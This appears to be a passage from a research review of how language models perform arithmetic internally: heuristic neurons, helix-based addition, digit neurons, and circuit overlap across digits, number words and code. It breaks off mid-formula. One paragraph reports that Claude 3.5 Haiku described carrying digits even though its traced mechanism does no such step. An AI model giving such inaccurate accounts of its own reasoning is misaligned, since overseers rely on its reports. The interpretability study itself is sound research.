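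Nikankin and colleagues used published checkpoints from Pythia's training to look for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced. They started at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic. Averaged over the checkpoints, 79% of the heuristics' contribution came from neurons that were also in the final set. Removing 25 neurons per layer associated with the heuristics brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The heuristics therefore seem to develop gradually, with no sign of a rival mechanism, but this evidence covers only training from step 23,000 onward, in a model that rarely subtracts correctly.

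These experiments show that the neurons contribute to the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the heuristics are the whole method. For neurons that raise answers directly, the labelling procedure already takes into account how much they raise the correct answer, so removing them is almost certain to hurt performance. Also, a rule like "the result ends in 8" describes when a neuron is active without explaining how that information is computed. A weighted sum of 226 and −68 is enough to place the result between 150 and 180. The last digit is harder to compute because it depends on the last digits of both numbers in a way that no weighted sum of their sizes can capture.

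### Adding by rotation

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J solved 80.5% of these, far more than in the other study, partly because the numbers were smaller and partly because the prompts included instructions.

They found that the models represent a number a roughly as a fixed linear combination of nine quantities:

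a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, at a position that repeats every T steps. A line combined with a circle is a helix, like a coiled spring, and this one is generalised to four circles. The circle for T = 10 encodes the last digit, and the circle for T = 2 encodes whether the number is even.

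Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. For example, to compute 36 + 59 on the circle with T = 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, the model adds 216 degrees (the position of 36) and 324 degrees (the position of 59). The sum is 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and 129.6 plus 212.4 gives 342 degrees, the position of 95. This circle could in principle provide the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Circles with a smaller T spread neighbours further apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers.

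To test whether the helix affects the model's answer, they ran the model on a different sum and patched in the state for the original first number. Patching in the complete state raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 in the best layer. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, more than a general nine-dimensional summary of the states (6.13) or a fitted polynomial (3.09). A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

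The helix did less well on other tasks. On "If x − a = 0, what is x", which requires no real calculation, it scored 4.56 out of 6.70, slightly below the general summary. The models probably encode something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out the stages in most detail for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. As in the other study, about 1% of the neurons accounted for most of the performance. With all other neurons fixed at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. The inputs to the important neurons rose and fell regularly with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Formulas fitted to these patterns preserved about 75% of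 the performance of the actual neurons.

What they could not find is the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

which needs products of the two inputs, but they were unable to isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, so rotation may be only one of several methods in use there. The evidence is good that numbers enter the calculation as waves and that a wave for the sum comes out, but the "algorithm" in between remains a guess.

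### Adding digit by digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for groups of neurons that each produce one digit of the answer. They gave Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B one solved example, followed by a three-digit addition or subtraction problem without carrying. For each digit's place, they selected neurons whose activation distinguished well between digit sums, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 2 in the units place.

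Baeumel and colleagues then swapped activations between problems. If the units neurons in "347 + 231 =" get their activations from "261 + 512 =", the answer should change from 578 to 573, because 261 + 512 is 773, which ends in 3. In Llama 3 8B, these swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the selection threshold that worked best for each group of neurons.

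The swaps also disturbed more than the target digit. In the units experiment on Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability on average. The intended answer gained 31, and other mixtures of digits from the two results gained 18. The remaining 30 points went to answers containing a digit from neither result. The groups therefore have distinct effects but are not cleanly separable.

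The digit groups are also large, containing on average 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The two figures measure different things, because Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their influence on the answer, and a neuron can vary with the digits of a sum but have little influence. The method of selection also changes how similar two operations look. Baeumel and colleagues found a 9% to 20% overlap between addition and subtraction among the top 100 neurons for each digit place, while Nikankin and colleagues found a 54% overlap between operators.

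A follow-up experiment tested a sum with a carry. The researchers took the units activations from "347 + 415 =", where 7 + 5 gives 12, and patched them into "347 + 231 =", whose answer is 578. If the patch had also transferred the carry, the answer would have become 582. Instead, the patch mainly raised the probability of 572, which has the new last digit but the old tens digit. So the units neurons determine the last digit without passing on a carry, and full column addition would need another part of the model to supply the carry.

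### Two paths, and the same feature in other texts

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku may have such a part, and it adds along two paths at once. The evidence comes from tracing how features influence one another. A feature is a pattern of internal activity, ideally with a recognisable meaning, that a separately trained network extracts.

For "36 + 59 =", features on the first path respond to approximate sizes, such as one number near 36 and another near 60, and activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, a feature responds to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. No step carries the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the first path already estimates the whole sum. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the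 ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that look nothing like a sum. One is a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that it ends at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, which shows that the model uses the feature there.

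The citation does not contain "1959". Features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0 supply the missing information, so the same addition feature can take one of its inputs from stored knowledge instead of from a digit token in the prompt. This counts against the idea that such components work only on the raw tokens of "a + b =". It doesn't show that they are independent of format, because the volume number and the year are still written in digits.

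The model can also use the result of an addition in different ways. In the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9" by default. Other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model writes "27", using 9 as an intermediate step.

### Do these accounts conflict?

These accounts often seem to describe the same neurons in different terms. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in a + b with a period of 5, and the neuron is active only near the top of the wave. It will then be active whenever the sum leaves a certain remainder when divided by 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the wave, while Nikankin and colleagues would label the neuron a modulo heuristic. Since that remainder depends only on the last digit of the sum, the neuron could also belong to a units group.

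Baeumel and colleagues propose this connection themselves. They examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons per layer in each digit group of Llama 3 8B. They found a neuron that responds to even results in the units group and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They present this as a small exploratory check, but it suggests that the heuristic and structural accounts may both be right. Claude's two paths are also consistent with this, since range rules resemble the approximate path and modulo rules resemble the path for the last digit.

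The two-path account might also explain the missing carry. When the researchers replaced only the units activations in "347 + 231 =", any estimate of the total would have stayed near 578. That is close to both 572 and 582, so the estimate would not strongly favour 582, the answer with the carry. This is only a possibility, because nobody seems to have tested it, and Claude and Llama are different models.

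But some disagreements are real. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to remainders for which the helix has no circle. In layer 29 of Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result is divisible by 8, and the ten numbers whose scores it raises most are all multiples of 16, including 192, 384 and 768. The helix's circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, can't easily produce that pattern. Such numbers are common in computing, so the model may have learned them as a group.

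The accounts also differ on how general the method is. A model that could rotate any two helices precisely enough would add correctly throughout the range those helices cover, whereas a model using a bag of heuristics would be reliable only where enough of its rules apply strongly. Isolating the step that turns two helices into one would help to decide between the accounts, but no one has done this.

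### Value, digits or token?

A neuron that responds to 226 could be responding to its size, its digits or just the token "226". The first MLP block of Llama3-8B seems to provide all three kinds of information. Nikankin and colleagues found that 1% of its neurons were enough for the arithmetic circuit. One of these neurons responds to size and is active for all numbers above 100. Another is active for numbers ending in 8. A third is active near 17 and near 170, which are far apart in value but begin with the same two characters, so it appears to respond to how a number is written.

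Digits seem to matter most for exact answers. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. A model that worked with noisy values would more often be off by 1 or 2.

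They then trained probes on the states for numbers below 2,000. Each probe predicted one digit as a position on a circle, and the probes' combined predictions were tested on numbers not used in training. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy was no more than about 20% in most other bases, and less than 1% when a single circle represented the entire value. Mistral's result is not surprising, because it splits numbers into separate digits. Llama, however, has a single token for every number up to 999, so it must have learned the digits from how people use numbers.

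These results are compatible with the helix. The T = 10 circle represents the units digit, and the T = 100 circle closely follows the tens digit. A straight line for size can also exist alongside the digits, as long as it is too imprecise to identify a number exactly. This mixture looks like a blend of string-like and numerical forms, and Baeumel and colleagues cite Marjieh and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that number representations can blend the two.

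The causal evidence that Llama uses digit representations is weaker than the probes suggest. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should change the digit by 5, so moving the 7 should turn 375 into 325. They got exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a close result in about half. A similar intervention on a linear representation of the number's value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit representations have some effect, but the model probably has other copies of the information or has already moved some of it elsewhere by layer 3.

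### Why sums in digits leave the format open

Strong evidence supports heuristics as a description of what the important neurons respond to. But Nikankin and colleagues wrote every number in digits, both in the original prompts and in the prompts they patched from, so their patching could miss components specific to digit notation.

When the researchers tested the circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average over digit prompts, so those averages still contained whatever all digit prompts have in common. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore means that the circuit is sufficient for digit sums when the rest of the model is in its usual state for digit sums. It doesn't measure what the same neurons do with "two hundred twenty-six minus sixty-eight". Finding out whether the neurons are format-specific requires testing them in another format, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*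 (2026) does with symbols, text and code.

It is unclear whether addition bypasses the shared semantic hub. Useful information about a number's size and digits exists after the first MLP block, well before the middle layers where the hub should be, and the heads that copy it need no context from the rest of the prompt. Both facts are consistent with a direct route from the digit tokens to the answer. But the heads that copy the two numbers in Llama3-8B are in layers 15 and 16, so a dozen or more earlier layers could have added a format-neutral representation at the same positions, and the heads might copy that instead.

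Another result from Levy and Geva makes the second reading plausible. They applied their digit probes, without further training, to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy peaked at 68.6% in layer 14, just before the heads copy the numbers to the last position in a sum written in digits. So at that depth the model encodes the digits of "twenty-two" and "22" in partly the same directions. The probe results don't show whether the heads copy those shared directions or the token-specific information that remains from earlier layers.

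## Do digits and number words use the same components?

Most language models are much worse at arithmetic in words than in digits. De Varda and colleagues gave 2,000 problems to 13 base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem added or subtracted two or three numbers of two or three digits, and half needed a carry. Each problem appeared in digits ("44 + 22 ="), in English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), and in Spanish and Italian words. Every prompt started with one solved example in the same format.

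Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English number words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. Every model followed this order. People who can add digits don't have to relearn addition for number words, so the drop suggests that part of the models' skill depends on notation.

The difficulty may lie in reading the numbers rather than adding them. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found a similar drop when they gave models arithmetic in numeral scripts and number formats that are rare in training data. Solved examples, or an explicit mapping between the unfamiliar numerals and familiar ones, greatly narrowed the gap. With this help in interpreting the symbols, the models could evidently do much of the arithmetic.

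### Finding a circuit when the answers are wrong

De Varda and colleagues used attribution patching to locate a separate circuit for each format. Researchers normally use this method to find components that favour the correct answer. That would make little sense in Italian, where the typical model gets over 90% of the problems wrong, because it would pick out neurons that support an answer the model usually doesn't give.

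They therefore used the model's own answers. Let x be "44 + 22 =" and x′ the sign-flipped version, "44 − 22 =". The model answers ŷ to the first and ŷ′ to the second, rightly or wrongly. Its preference between the two answers, on any prompt z, is

m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z)

They put this preference on a scale where the sign-flipped prompt scores 0 and the original scores 1:

M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

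De Varda and colleagues used M to score only the MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt. They averaged each neuron's scores over all problems in a format and took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit for that format.

The numbers stay the same when the sign flips, so a neuron that responds only to the size of the first number has the same activation both times and scores zero. The comparison also leaves out attention heads and earlier positions, where the model reads the numbers. It therefore mostly covers how the model combines the numbers and writes the answer.

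### How much is an overlap of 0.145?

The English circuit had an average overlap of 0.145 with the same model's digit circuit, the Spanish circuit 0.078 and the Italian circuit 0.069. These figures are easier to interpret as shares. If two circuits of equal size have a fraction s of their neurons in common, then

overlap = s / (2 − s), and so s = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap)

For two random selections of 1% of the neurons, s is 0.01, which gives the overlap of about 0.005 mentioned earlier.

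| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Share of each circuit in common | Overlap relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 29 times |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 16 times |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 14 times |

The English overlap is about 29 times chance, but three quarters of the neurons in each circuit are not in the other. In a model with 400,000 MLP neurons, each circuit would have 4,000 neurons, and the two would share about 1,000.

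Hanna and colleagues use an exact test for whether an overlap could be accidental. With N components in the model and circuits of size n and K, the probability that random circuits share exactly k components is

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the model with 400,000 neurons, the expected number of shared neurons is 4,000 × 4,000 / 400,000 = 40, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 1,000 is some 150 standard deviations above that. With circuits this large, even a trivial amount of sharing would pass the test, so statistical significance is not very informative.

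Random selection is also too easy a baseline, since important neurons may cluster in certain layers. If both circuits lay entirely in the last quarter of the model, each would contain 4% of the neurons there, and the overlap expected by chance would rise to about 0.02. The English overlap of 0.145 would still be about seven times that. The overlap between unrelated tasks is a better baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, in five models. The neuron circuits overlapped only when the tasks were closely related, so general-purpose neurons alone are unlikely to explain the 0.145.

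The highest overlap one could reasonably expect is well below 1, though. When Li and Subramani used two discovery methods on the same task, the resulting neuron circuits had an average overlap of only 0.16. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* notes that one widely used method produces significantly different circuits when only the sample of prompts changes. These results come from other models and selection rules, so they don't set a precise ceiling for the overlap de Varda and colleagues measured. One could find that ceiling by splitting the digit problems in half, extracting a circuit from each half and measuring the overlap between the two. De Varda and colleagues don't report this, so their overlap of 0.145 could be a small part of what is attainable or most of it.

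Two features of the comparison probably lower the overlap. First, Llama represents "66" as a single token but "sixty-six" as several, so at the last position of the prompt the model needs the whole sum for digits but mainly the tens for words. Second, late neurons that raise the score of "66" would do little to raise the score of "sixty". Even a model with a hub needs such output neurons, and comparing overlap layer by layer would help separate them from the neurons that do the arithmetic.

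The English circuit also averages over all problems, including the nearly two thirds that the typical model gets wrong. If a model uses its digit neurons when it correctly solves problems like "forty-four plus twenty-two" but does something else when it fails, the average will understate how much its successful arithmetic overlaps across formats.

### Which word problems engage the digit circuit

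There is good evidence that models draw on the digit circuit more when they solve a word problem than when they fail. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit and called the total the problem's loading on that circuit. Correctly solved problems had a higher loading than the others in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers.

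Loading correlated positively and significantly with correctness in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. At a correlation of 0.38, loading accounts for only about 14% of the variation in correctness.

Accuracy was close to zero at low loadings. At higher loadings, the models solved more problems but still made many errors, and their success on a given problem was harder to predict. A model almost always fails without engaging the digit circuit, but it can engage the circuit and still fail for other reasons.

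That is what one would expect if digits and number words share a calculation but have separate conversions before and after it. If either conversion fails or the calculation never starts, the answer will be wrong even if the other steps work.

Attribution scores only estimate the effect of an intervention, so de Varda and colleagues also ran the intervention. They gave the model the sign-flipped prompt, replaced the activations of the digit-circuit neurons at the last position with those from the original prompt, and measured how much of the preference for the original answer this restored. The model had more often solved the problems on which more of the preference was restored. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format and significant in 32, and it was much larger than for random neurons.

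This shows that the digit circuit affects answers in words, but not that those answers depend on it. Testing that would require ablating the digit circuit on word problems the model normally solves and checking whether the model then fails. The patched activations also always came from a prompt in the same format, so the same neuron could carry different information in digits and in English.

### Is the digit circuit special?

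De Varda and colleagues started from digits mainly because the models are good at them. In Llama-3.1-8B, they repeated the analysis with a balanced sample of 1,600 solved and 400 unsolved problems for each format. With these samples, a circuit from any format predicted success in every other format. The digit circuit's loadings correlated with success on word problems at 0.30 to 0.38, and the word circuits' loadings correlated with success on digit problems at 0.26 to 0.28. De Varda and colleagues take this as a sign that all four formats draw on one arithmetic circuit to different degrees.

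A digit circuit extracted only from wrongly answered problems was nearly useless, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. This fits the idea that the relevant neurons are involved in successful arithmetic rather than in responding to digits. But this circuit came from only 400 problems, while the circuit from correct answers came from 1,600, so some of the difference may be noise.

The results across whole models are harder to interpret. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were better at sums written in English words, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was weaker for Spanish (0.58) and Italian (0.47, not significant). With 13 models, four of them from the Qwen family, general ability could easily explain much of this pattern, since better models may both do more arithmetic correctly in words and have more orderly circuits.

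On Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues also compared loading with two probes trained on digit problems and two measures of the model's confidence as predictors of whether an answer would be right. The best of the four alternatives was answer entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They then divided the explained variance in correctness among the predictors by averaging each one's contribution over every order of adding them.

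| Format | Variance attributed to loading | Variance attributed to answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish words | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian words | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes in all three languages, although the probes were trained on labelled examples and predicted success on digit problems very well. Entropy was clearly better than loading in Spanish and Italian, and it is much easier to compute, so someone who only wants to know which answers to trust should probably look at entropy first. Loading is more useful here because it connects success to particular neurons.

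Using the same neurons still does not necessarily mean following the same procedure. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why overlap and generalisation go together, or of when they would not.

### The same expressions with a different task

Kisako and colleagues found that circuits depend mainly on the operation the model has to perform and much less on whether the problem is in digits or words. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Qwen3, varying both the task and the format.

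| Task | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is" | 5 |
| Calculating in words | "The answer to two times one plus three equals is" | five |
| Spelling out | "The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is" | two times one plus three |
| Writing as a formula | "The numerical formula for two times one plus three is" | 2 * 1 + 3 |

If vocabulary determined the circuit, the circuit for calculating in digits should resemble the one for spelling out, which has the same input, or the one for writing as a formula, which also produces digits. The circuits for spelling out and writing as a formula should have the least in common, because spelling out converts digits to words and writing as a formula converts words to digits.

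Kisako and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They extracted circuits made of the top 2.5% of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, using 500 pairs of prompts per task, and measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling-out circuit had a faithfulness of 0.94 on writing formulas, and the formula circuit had a faithfulness of 0.97 on spelling out. The two conversions apparently use almost the same edges, even though they run in opposite directions.

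The circuits for calculation were also largely interchangeable:

| Model | Digit circuit on digits | Word circuit on digits | Word circuit on words | Digit circuit on words | Spelling-out circuit on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
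| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

In every model but Gemma, the circuit for calculating in words did about as well on digits as the digit circuit. This is strong evidence against a complete separation between digits and number words, at least at the level of edges.

The last column makes the result less impressive. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression, which requires no calculation, reached 80% of the digit circuit's own score on calculation. Even the circuit for subject–verb agreement, such as completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", reached 0.24. Many of the edges shared by the two calculation circuits therefore probably do general work, such as reading the prompt or copying numbers to the last position. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85 on that task, the conversion circuits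 transferred less well to other tasks. Surplus edges in the fixed-size circuits had probably caused some of the earlier transfer.

The calculation circuits are also incomplete. A score of 0.60 means that the top 2.5% of edges leave out 40% of the model's preference for the right answer. By comparison, the spelling-out circuit scored 0.98 on its own task. The arithmetic that the calculation circuits miss could be more specific to one format than the part they capture.

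Kisako and colleagues also asked the models which part of an expression to calculate first. For "6 + 2 * 5", the answer is "2 * 5". In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for this task had a faithfulness of only 0.24 on calculating in digits, the same as the agreement circuit. The researchers suspect that the models don't work through an expression step by step and may instead use something like a bag of heuristics. In a similar task, the models had to give the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The circuits for the two parsing tasks had a faithfulness of only 0.14 and 0.18 on each other's task, so two tasks that both require finding structure in the input don't necessarily use similar circuits.

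### Neurons, edges and prompts

Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so the choice of models can't be the main reason their emphasis differs. A more important reason is that one compares neurons and the other compares connections (edges) between much larger components. An MLP block in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B has more than ten thousand neurons. If digits and words activated entirely different neurons in the same blocks, and those blocks exchanged information with the same attention heads, the edge circuits could be identical even though the neuron circuits shared no neurons.

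Li and Subramani show that whether tasks appear to share components depends on the size of the components examined. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as ablating its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one discovery method. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks, but they varied a great deal even between problems of the same kind. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's individual circuits covered only about 4% of a typical individual circuit.

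The two studies also used different prompts. Kisako and colleagues put both kinds of calculation inside the same English sentence, "The answer to … is", while de Varda and colleagues used bare expressions that shared no words between digits and English. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so a common template should make two formats look more alike. The template can't be the whole explanation, because spelling out and writing as a formula have different templates and still transfer almost perfectly.

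The choice of corrupted prompts also affects which components are compared. Kisako and colleagues replaced the whole expression with another, so their circuits include the edges that transmit the numbers. De Varda and colleagues changed only the signs and looked only at the last position, so their comparison leaves out many of the components that read numbers.

Finally, the problems in Kisako and colleagues' study were easier, with numbers up to 50 and answers below 200. Llama-3.1-8B solved 96.0% of them in digits and 85.2% in words, a much smaller gap than between the medians in de Varda and colleagues' study. If models fail on problems written in words when they don't engage the common circuit, easier problems should produce more similar circuits. This is a guess, because neither study varied difficulty while keeping everything else the same, but sorting the problems by the size of their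 numbers could test it.

### Why low overlap is weak evidence

Overlap and faithfulness can suggest different degrees of similarity between tasks, even within one study. *大規模言語モデル内における文法回路と計算回路の重なり* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), an earlier Japanese version of the work, reports averages for a slightly different set of tasks. In Qwen3-8B, mean edge overlap was 0.283 for pairs of arithmetic tasks and 0.236 for pairs of one arithmetic and one language task. The expected overlap for random circuits of this size is about 0.013, so these figures are 22 and 19 times chance. Compared only with chance, arithmetic and grammar would look almost as closely related as two kinds of arithmetic. Faithfulness separates them much better, with means of 0.716 for the arithmetic pairs and 0.379 for the mixed pairs after scaling by each task's own circuit.

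Hanna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between node overlap and cross-task faithfulness, mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually do. The two measures can diverge because intermediate overlap predicts little about faithfulness. Circuits for comparing prices and for continuing increasing number sequences had a node overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. The circuits for capitals and categories had a similar overlap of 0.58, but only the category circuit worked well on the other task.

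Which components two circuits share can matter more than how many. In one well-studied task, the model has to name the person who receives something. One circuit for this task contained at least 90% of the nodes that researchers had found by hand, yet its faithfulness was zero. Another circuit failed, probably because it lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that measures which count every edge equally may miss a core set of edges that stays the same while the others change.

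There are signs of a shared core in arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* found that the neurons used for symbols, code and word problems overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 per layer, and overlapped less as the circuits grew. De Varda and colleagues selected 1% of neurons, which would average about 140 per layer in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Their selection may therefore have included many lower-ranked neurons, which tend to be more format-specific.

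Circuits can differ even when the computation is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models on copying a token from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but they worked on each other's prompts, and in all but the smallest model, the components shared by most of the circuits preserved at least 99% of circuit performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common tokens also worked. Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference phantom specialization. The same tests did find a difference in small transformers trained to use two rules that relied on different components, so the tests can detect real specialization.

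The lesson doesn't apply to every pair of circuits that look different. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found variants of a single task where neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. It also notes that transfer in one direction is ambiguous, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only share some parts.

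So an overlap of 0.145 is compatible with one procedure for digits and English words, and also with two procedures that share some neurons. De Varda and colleagues patched the digit circuit's activations into a word problem and measured what share of the preference this restored. The average share could have helped to decide between these explanations, because it would have been much like a faithfulness score for the digit circuit on words. However, they report only how the share correlates with correct answers.

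### What common neurons imply about the input

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that digits and number words use entirely separate circuits. Their results fit better with a shared core plus format-specific parts, and in the neuron comparison the format-specific parts could be a majority.

A common core is also some evidence for a shared representation. In the models that these two studies tested, each MLP neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of them after a nonlinear function. The input weights never change, so the neuron's activation depends only on how far the residual stream points in two fixed directions. If a neuron is strongly active for sums near 66 in both formats, then "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" must both produce states that point far enough in those directions to activate it, even if the states differ in other ways. The shared part could be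 small, and it could arise just before the neuron rather than in an earlier hub.

But that argument requires the neuron to respond to the same thing in both formats, and being in both circuits doesn't show that it does. A neuron could respond to sums near 66 in digits and to the word "plus" in English, and still count as shared. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare the neuron's activation patterns in the two formats, or transfer its activation from one format to the other and check whether the answer changes as expected.

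## Do word problems and code use the same arithmetic neurons?

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three base Llama models the same calculations in digits, as Python code and as word problems. They concluded that one compact set of neurons does the arithmetic in all three formats. They also concluded, with weaker support, that when a model fails in one format, those neurons are usually in the wrong state.

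In every format, the next token after the prompt was the answer, a number from 0 to 999 in digits. The late neurons therefore had to produce the same tokens for every format. This makes overlap more likely than in the study by de Varda and colleagues, where sums written in number words also had answers in number words.

### Ranking the neurons

Naganna and colleagues first trained probes to read the answer from the state at the last position. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes' accuracy rose above 50% at layer 19 in all three formats and peaked at layer 29, at between 92% and 97%. The researchers then looked for important neurons at the last position from layer 16 onwards, to include the layers just before the answer appears.

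The researchers ranked the neurons in two stages, using 100 correctly solved prompts for each operator and format. They first used attribution patching to quickly estimate the effect of every neuron. They then patched the 2,000 highest-ranked neurons in each layer one at a time and measured the actual effect. A layer has about 14,000 MLP neurons, so patching every neuron in 16 layers on 100 prompts would take more than 22 million runs. Patching only 2,000 per layer reduces this to 3.2 million.

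The first stage scored each neuron by its mean estimated effect plus one standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation favours neurons with inconsistent effects, although Naganna and colleagues say the score favours large and consistent ones. If one neuron has an effect of 0.1 on each of 100 prompts and another has an effect of 1 on ten of them and none on the rest, both have a mean of 0.1, but the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.4. This may still be a sensible way to choose candidates, because a heuristic neuron that raises only answers between 150 and 180 cannot matter for most sums. The final ranking, after the second stage, used only the average measured effect.

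The overlap between the three formats peaked at 50 to 100 neurons per layer. With randomly chosen sets, it would keep rising as the sets grew, so the neurons common to all formats must be concentrated near the top of the rankings. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the shared set that was later classified had 784 neurons. If it came from the top 200 per layer, the number the method retains, then about a quarter of each format's 3,200 neurons were in all three circuits. Three random selections of 3,200 neurons would share fewer than one neuron on average.

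These circuits describe only successful arithmetic, because for each format the researchers discarded the problems that the model got wrong. Multiplication was affected most. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of 2,520 multiplication problems in code, 75% in digits and 65% in word problems. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, solved 73%, 21% and 48%, so its digit circuit for multiplication reflects about a fifth of the problems.

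### Keeping or removing the shared neurons

In one test, Naganna and colleagues kept the shared neurons active and set all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards to their average activations. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when they built the shared set from about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more neurons and improved more gradually. In another test, they set only the shared neurons to their averages, and faithfulness fell quickly in all three formats. Doing this to the same number of random neurons had little effect.

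The knockout results are good evidence that the formats depend on some of the same late neurons. The keep-only results are a little harder to interpret because of how the researchers measured performance. Their faithfulness score is based on the ratio

logit of the correct answer / highest logit of any token

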